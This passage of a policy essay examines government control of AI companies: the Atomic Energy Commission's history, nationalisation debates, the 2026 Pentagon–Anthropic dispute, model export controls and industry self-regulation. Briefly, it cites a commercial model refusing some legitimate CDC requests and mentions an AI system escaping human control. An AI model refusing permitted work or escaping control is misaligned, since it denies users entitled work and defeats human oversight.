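Later that year the five commissioners asked Congress to loosen the monopoly. Time magazine reported their warning that "complete Government dominance" could change American society as much as nuclear power could. Congress then allowed companies to own reactors, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

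The new law required the Commission to make weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these three tasks "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" and shows how quickly they conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's expert advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The Commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the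 company settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

Walker does not attribute this to corruption. The commissioners feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian nuclear power, and Congress was threatening to make the Commission build plants itself if private companies did not. Officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. A government determined to beat China at AI would be tempted to make the same assumption about safety.

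The conflict grew worse as reactors became larger. *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a chapter in the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the Atomic Energy Commission moved money from research on the safety of existing reactors to its favoured breeder programme, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. Then, in small-scale experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water ran out through a simulated break without reaching the core, which suggested that emergency cooling systems might fail. The result was far from conclusive, because the model core was only nine inches long and differed from a real one in many ways. But the Commission tried to keep it from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

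Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. Safety was only one reason Congress split the Commission. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably faster. The two successors began work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC became the regulator, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, handled energy research and development. Congressional staff had considered such a split in the 1950s and advised against it, mainly because they expected trouble recruiting qualified people for purely regulatory work. An AI regulator would find recruiting even harder because it would have to compete with salaries at AI companies.

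The NRC naturally takes a favourable view of its own creation. In NRC (2014), a post on the agency's blog, its historian credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The official history claims more modestly that plans to develop nuclear power could no longer override safety judgments so easily. The split did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which about half of a reactor's core melted.

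Opponents of nationalised AI often cite the Atomic Energy Commission. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, the lobbyist James Erwin calls the Commission a cautionary tale and says its partnership with industry failed. He argues that electricity might have become almost free if the Commission had not focused on weapons, a hope that Walker calls far-fetched. Erwin is right that the Commission neglected safety and damaged public trust. But its worst regulatory failures came after 1954, when private companies owned reactors and the Commission was urging them to build more. These failures are evidence against having one agency both promote and regulate an industry, which can happen without state ownership.

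### Thierer and Lukianoff on AI

Adam Thierer applied this tradition to AI in his June 2026 R Street Institute article against government control. President Trump had just said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

Thierer argues that markets find out what works by letting many firms try different ideas. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. He thinks America's advantage over China comes from private investment and competition, and that America would lose it by copying China's centralised methods. He also expects government owners to interfere with what models say, since decisions about a model's design and acceptable answers would become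 political.

Thierer cites reports on state-owned companies from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The reports describe "politically motivated ownership interference", unclear responsibility and a lack of accountability. The OECD also warns that politicians can use such companies for patronage and party funding. The passages Thierer quotes do not show how common these abuses are, or compare state-owned companies with private ones in the same industry. Konisky and Teodoro's study of public and private facilities is better evidence for that comparison, and it found a real but small difference. The Commission's naval reactor programme shows that a state enterprise with a clear purpose can do excellent technical work. However, it is easier to tell whether a reactor can drive a submarine than whether politicians have slanted a chatbot.

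Greg Lukianoff warned a congressional subcommittee that government control of AI could harm the production of knowledge (Lukianoff, 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). He sees knowledge as the product of a long, decentralised process in which people test one another's claims and remove errors. AI could speed this up enormously. But if most people relied on a few models and officials decided what those models could discuss, nobody would have a rival model to expose the mistakes. Control over the AI that scientists and journalists use could also affect which questions they ask and what they write, whereas ordinary censorship suppresses existing books and articles.

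The R Street Institute's later article *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* adds that a model trained to lie about forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on everything else. If so, censorship would also make an AI less useful to the government that controls it. This might deter that government from censoring if it mainly wants good science, but probably not if it mainly wants to stay in power.

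Thierer quotes Lukianoff to argue against nationalisation, but Lukianoff was testifying about AI regulation. He thought a government monopoly was less likely than a few existing companies dominating the market with the state's help. He did not trust those companies to dominate without that help either, because he believed their models shared the biases of university-trained experts. His argument is for a large number of competing models. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* later used the same argument against laws passed by individual American states.

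### Which dangers need state ownership

Some of these dangers arise only if the government owns AI companies, while others arise under almost any regulation. The dangers also depend largely on how much discretion officials have.

| Danger | State ownership | Licences that officials can refuse at their discretion | Published safety rules that bind every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials give jobs and contracts to allies | High | Low | Low |
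| Officials dictate what a model says | High, by direct order | High, by threatening the licence | Low, unless the rules cover content |
| The state shields an unsafe company | High, because the state shares its losses | High, if the state depends on a few companies | Moderate, through weak enforcement |
| Officials keep out new rivals | High | High | Moderate, if compliance is expensive |
| Companies lobby for weaker rules | High | High | High |

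Thierer's best example of political pressure on speech involves companies that the government licenses but does not own. In 2026 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The law lets the commission judge whether broadcasters serve "the public interest", and an AI licensing law with an equally vague standard would invite the same abuse. A law that only required developers to protect their models from theft and test whether the models could help make a biological weapon would give officials much less opportunity to punish speech they dislike.

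Ownership would still make censorship easier. A private developer can sue a government that punishes it for its model's answers, because the Constitution protects private speech. The managers of a state-owned developer would be unlikely to sue their owner. Courts might also treat the model's answers as the government's own speech, and American law generally allows a government to take sides when it speaks for itself. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* sensibly urges Congress both to reject federal stakes in AI companies and to limit how agencies can use the powers they already have.

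### Would a captured regulator be worse than none?

Regulatory capture is a strange argument for self-regulation, because the danger of capture is that companies shape their own rules, and under self-regulation they write those rules themselves. Even a regulator that gives in to the industry on half its decisions constrains it on the rest.

Capture can still leave the public worse off than having no regulator. An industry that controls a regulator can use the law to punish newcomers who ignore its rules, which it could not do with a voluntary code of conduct. People may also become less careful because they think an official is watching. These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, and Stigler's paper contains a hint about how. He thought lecturing commissioners about the public interest was pointless, because their behaviour would change only if their political support did. In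 his licensing study, vets faced an organised group of customers, the livestock farmers, and states with more livestock were slower to license vets. Banks, hospitals and power companies have a comparable interest in safe AI, since each could lose a great deal from a single attack, and they can afford to lobby for it.

The nuclear record also shows that even a compromised regulator can restrain an industry. In 1968 most American nuclear plants released less than 3% of the radioactive liquid that the rules allowed. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold, despite industry protests. Its regulatory staff imposed other requirements that companies opposed, and the NRC later brought about safety improvements at working reactors, according to its own published history. Better engineering and fear of lawsuits deserve some of the credit. Utilities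 at first refused to cool the hot water they discharged into rivers, and gave way largely because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity were costing them more than cooling towers would. But such outside pressure is also different from letting companies police themselves.

Thierer's alternative depends on correcting mistakes after they happen. He credits the internet's success to a culture in which entrepreneurs could "experiment, iterate, fail, and try again". That is good policy for a shopping app, and probably for most uses of AI, because a company can withdraw a bad product and courts can compensate the people it harmed. It does not work for a stolen model that helps someone start a pandemic, or for an AI system that escapes human control. Such cases need rules in advance, even though the people writing them will get some wrong.

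Bad regulation can also last a long time. The Civil Aeronautics Board's mistakes hurt airline passengers for about forty years, and AI may go through several generations of technology in a single year. Still, Congress could abolish the Board because voters and senators were free to learn how badly it worked. If a government controlled what AI told people about the government's performance, this kind of correction would be harder. The danger of irreversible mistakes is therefore a reason to adopt early rules on security and testing, but also a reason to oppose state control over what models say.

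## How governments gain control without owning the companies

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, used the term "soft nationalization" for the gradual build-up of indirect government control over AI companies. They listed thirteen sets of levers in four groups: oversight and management of the companies; limits on development, customers, uses and computing power; security rules for staff, research and systems; and shareholdings or special taxes. They expected officials to use more of these levers as worries about national security grew, and to take companies over completely only as a last resort.

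Cheng and Katzke reasoned that a government worried about cyberattacks or China can usually get what it wants from a company without the legal and financial trouble of buying it. A government terrified of superintelligence might buy it anyway. But their forecast has held up well so far. During 2026 the US government used, requested or publicly considered levers from all four groups.

### The main levers in American law

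| Lever | Legal basis | What the government can demand | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Procurement law, plus two statutes on supply-chain risk | Any lawful term, as the price of a sale | Courts, with deference on national security |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Priority for its orders, and information about the industry | Courts |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A licence before foreigners get access | Mainly the Commerce Department itself |
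| Early access to models | Executive Order 14409 | Nothing formally, since the scheme is voluntary | Nobody, unless a request becomes an order |
| Security clearances | The president's authority over state secrets | Vetting of staff and buildings, and limits on foreign ownership | Mostly internal appeals |
| Equity stakes | A negotiated agreement, sometimes in return for grants or permits | Whatever rights come with the shares | Shareholders, through the courts |

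The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of their other business. It also lets officials collect information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump later revoked that requirement. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. An emergency alone does not let a president seize a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

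Companies have much less protection against export controls. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence, and giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. An online service that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to shut out both. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. Officials can use this power to bargain. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences, although the law forbids charging fees for licence applications.

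Security clearances give the government more control over a company as more of its work becomes secret. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since mostly left clearance decisions to officials. If the government classified frontier training, as it would in Aschenbrenner's state project, it could decide who worked in the field.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it gives, because the terms vary so much. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants into shares, but it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Yet it kept a US Steel plant open by using a single special share, known as a "golden share". A golden share with a veto over model releases would therefore give officials more control over an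 AI company than a tenth of its ordinary shares. When President Trump floated stakes in AI companies in June 2026, the main attraction was a share of the profits for the public, an idea that Senator Sanders's bill would take much further. A stake does not in itself prevent any particular harm. The government and the company would probably negotiate it in private, and outsiders would have little chance to object before the deal was signed.

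### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits caused no trouble for more than a year. According to the findings of fact in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

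That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

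Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

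Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power, so enforcing it could have destroyed Anthropic.

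The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained, among other things, that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The security case and the two rulings

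The government's best argument is that commanders need to know what their software will do. The D.C. Circuit accepted it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation already under way. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its rules. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also has a democratic argument, since voters elected the president but not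 Amodei.

The evidence of actual danger was much weaker. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them technically. The government cited one incident in which the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In another, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. It later dropped this claim and argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update, although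 the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. One, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may do the same or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the 2018 law, and companies have 60 days to request a review.

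Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, and that the statute did not authorise Hegseth's boycott. She found that the department had ignored required procedures, and that the record did not show what milder measures it had considered. But she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

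On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. It found that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It also found that the exclusion punished the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, without requiring bad intent. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, fears that the majority's reading turns ordinary licence terms into security threats. For example, a software company that openly forbids customers to use its product for choosing bombing targets might now qualify as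 a supply-chain risk if the department thinks the term unreasonable.

Read together, the two rulings allow the department to stop buying Claude and to keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but not to organise a boycott of Anthropic's other business. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael insisted, after a ruling against the department, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings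 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department avoided the risk that a supplier's restrictions would interfere with an operation, but it could also have done so by accepting Amodei's offer and changing suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they came back into force, and the government did not dispute this. Lin's injunction prevented most of that loss. A smaller company might not have been able to afford two lawsuits or survive until a judge acted.

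This case supports the premise that officials will use control over AI for political ends, though the appeal judges disagreed with Lin about the motive. It also shows the limits of relying on companies to refuse, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, but a law against AI-driven mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

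### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order opens by condemning "overly burdensome regulation", and much of it concerns the defence of government computers. It also created a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes how the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

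The security argument for early access is strong. A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them helps whoever gets it first, and a month's warning lets defenders repair the most important systems before criminals can use the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the order a good basis for regulation and regrets only that it is not mandatory. Another article in Just Security points out that the president could not have made it mandatory without a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

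The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to Mythos and its publicly available counterpart, Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. According to Conner, the models returned on 1 July.

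It is hard to tell how much harm this prevented. Foreign hackers may have lost nineteen days of access to an excellent tool, and American software companies may have used the time to fix flaws. But American defenders also lost access to the public model, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government acted in "near-total secrecy". The left-leaning think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that an administration fighting Anthropic in court singled out Anthropic's models without having to explain itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticises "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and adds that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

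The companies had no practical way to appeal the ban, because the export-control law keeps most ordinary challenges out of court and a constitutional claim would probably have taken longer than the ban lasted. Customers who lost access had even less recourse. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi relayed a call for lawyers to work out who besides the companies had the right to sue.

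OpenAI then limited a release without being ordered to. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI did not want the government to go on deciding who gets new models first. RANE also warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors. On 8 July, news broke that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

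A delay of about two weeks is worthwhile if it stops even one serious attack, and vetted partners could use the time to look for problems. But OpenAI had no decision to appeal, because it had formally agreed to a request. It had also just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited launch, concluded that the voluntary scheme was really an involuntary system of advance approval. A right-leaning institute and a left-leaning one both reached this conclusion, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan.

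### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in September to enforce a request for information about the framework. In mid-October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still could not determine which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether companies that followed it could share their models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

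It is sensible for the government to keep its exact tests secret, because companies could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried it most. But publishing a list of the models covered, the deadlines and the ways to contest a decision would not help anyone build a weapon. Without published rules, officials could quietly favour their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to a new model before an election, or who delays one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. It does not claim that either has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if it did.

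These events are awkward for both sides of the argument over regulation. Opponents of licensing laws fear that such laws will grow into government control. In June 2026 the United States had no licensing law for AI, and the government took control of releases anyway, using a statute meant for exports and an order that disclaimed licensing. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy". Without a law, the companies had to deal with officials who had broad powers and had published no rules, rather than being left to regulate themselves. An AI statute would not necessarily have been better, since a vague one could have given the same officials more power. But a statute can require published criteria, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge, none of which the companies got in June.

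### Registration and party influence in China

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The models' output must also conform to "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how registration turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over both the products and their output. It warns that American officials who vet models before release could likewise start with reasonable safety conditions and move on to political ones.

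The Communist Party also influences companies through party organisations inside many of them and through state-backed investors, which hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The investor in the ByteDance subsidiary also received a board seat.

The Chinese system is more open in one respect, because developers can read the basic rules, while the American framework remains secret. The greater difference is that American companies can openly challenge the government. Anthropic publicly criticised the president's policy, sued his defence secretary and won in one of two courts, and newspapers reported all of it. A Chinese company could not realistically do the same. American indirect control is therefore less complete than China's, as long as courts and the press remain willing to challenge the government.

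### Cryptography and the limits on controlling research

In early December 2026 the dispute moved from selling AI to doing research with it. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

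The agency had good reason to worry, because banks, hospitals and armies rely on encryption, and replacing a broken method takes years. But an agency that also breaks codes may want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it, so it is not a neutral judge of what to keep secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

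The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. As far as the public can tell, the agency got some of the protection it wanted without issuing an order that a court could review, and the companies kept the right to continue.

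If the agency wanted to compel them, its best precedent would be the Atomic Energy Act. Under the act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without access to classified documents. In 1979 the government used the act to get a temporary court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could use the act to silence people who have had no access to secrets.

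Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. Any such law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, under which courts allow the government to forbid publication in advance only in extreme cases. Courts might uphold a ban on publishing a working method for breaking one widely used cipher, but they probably would not uphold a ban on research that makes AI more capable, because it would cover a large part of ordinary computer science. Controls on research are also harder to justify than controls on dangerous products, since a paper can help defenders as much as attackers.

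It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects models themselves. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on encryption software, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that source code was speech. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before anyone settled the question. A model's weights are even harder to classify because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any licensing scheme for weights should include protections for speech, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court has required such protections from film censors since 1965. Censors must decide quickly, and if they want to ban a film, they must go to court themselves and prove their case. Under a similar rule, the Commerce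 Department would have had to defend its withdrawal of Fable before a judge within days.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, are the hardest to control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating them. Since 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it risky to extend old laws to new technology. The practical obstacle is worse, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government was able to make Anthropic withdraw Fable in June because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have recalled copies from thousands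 of private machines.

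## How industry self-regulation works and how well AI companies have kept to it

Without export controls, nobody in government could have overruled Anthropic's judgment that Fable was ready for release. The position under study would leave all such decisions to the companies, so it needs evidence that companies hold back releases even when this costs them money.

### Why companies restrain themselves

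A company can suffer for its competitors' mistakes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A major cause was the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The industry's own polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish between one company and another. Careful companies therefore had a reason to make careless ones improve. Nash studied the environmental codes that trade associations impose on their members and found them only in industries that the public or the government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

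Fear of the law has a similar effect. The American chemical industry's trade association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and an industry that looks responsible gives legislators less reason to act. Lawsuits and insurance premiums also make carelessness expensive, at least when victims can trace the harm to the company that caused it.

AI companies also face pressure from their staff, because top researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to use this to start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He is describing his own strategy, so his account deserves some scepticism, but other companies did copy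 Anthropic's best-known safety policy. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Many employees doubt that this kind of pressure is enough. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

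### Why restraint breaks down

Self-regulation is difficult because a company pays the whole cost of its own restraint but shares the benefit with its competitors. In an invented example, two companies each decide whether to take a precaution that costs 6. Each precaution improves the whole industry's reputation, which is worth 4 to each company. The table shows the net gain or loss for each company, with company A's first.

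| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A skips it | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it skips the precaution, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had taken it.

A penalty of more than 2 for skipping the precaution would change both decisions. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to be more than 4. Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a company that skips the precaution can release its product sooner and so takes business worth 3 from a more careful competitor. Skipping is now better by 5, so even a penalty that always applies would have to be more than 5.

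Some companies will take precautions anyway. If company A is so large or well known that its own precaution is worth 7 to it, it should take the precaution, at a cost of 6, whatever company B does. Companies that compete for years can also respond to a rival's cheating by abandoning restraint themselves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, but this deters cheating only if they notice it in time.

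*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds two problems that particularly affect voluntary schemes, adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, the companies with the worst records join because membership makes them look as responsible as everyone else. In moral hazard, members adopt the rules on paper but skip the expensive work because nobody checks.

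### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, agreed to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but each company set its own targets, so it could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

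Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside checks, and when King and Lenox wrote in 2000, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

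To test whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and what it made, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

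Companies in the programme were larger and better known than the others, and polluted more than expected for their size and products. They then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than companies outside the programme. A stricter test of whether a company's progress changed when it joined or left found no statistically significant effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made its members worse, though they found no sign that it improved them.

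Dangerous emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but this does not prove that self-regulation worked, because progress sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison, and the statistical models explained little of the variation in progress. But Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar collective-action problems in the programme. The association eventually tightened its rules. The Duke Chronicle (2002) quoted an industry representative as saying that the programme had a new management system and a mandatory security programme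 with outside verification.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear reactors created a much stronger scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO's experienced staff inspect each plant together with engineers from other companies. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO has the final say.

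Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe how INPO enforces its standards. Inspection reports are confidential, but a plant's rating affects its insurance. If managers do not fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to executives being replaced or a plant being shut down. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

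The companies had a strong financial reason to accept this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor is expensive enough, the owners of all the others have to help pay for it. Devanney, a harsh critic of American nuclear regulators, argues that this law made the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. A company that skipped precautions was therefore risking its competitors' money, and they could act through INPO to stop it.

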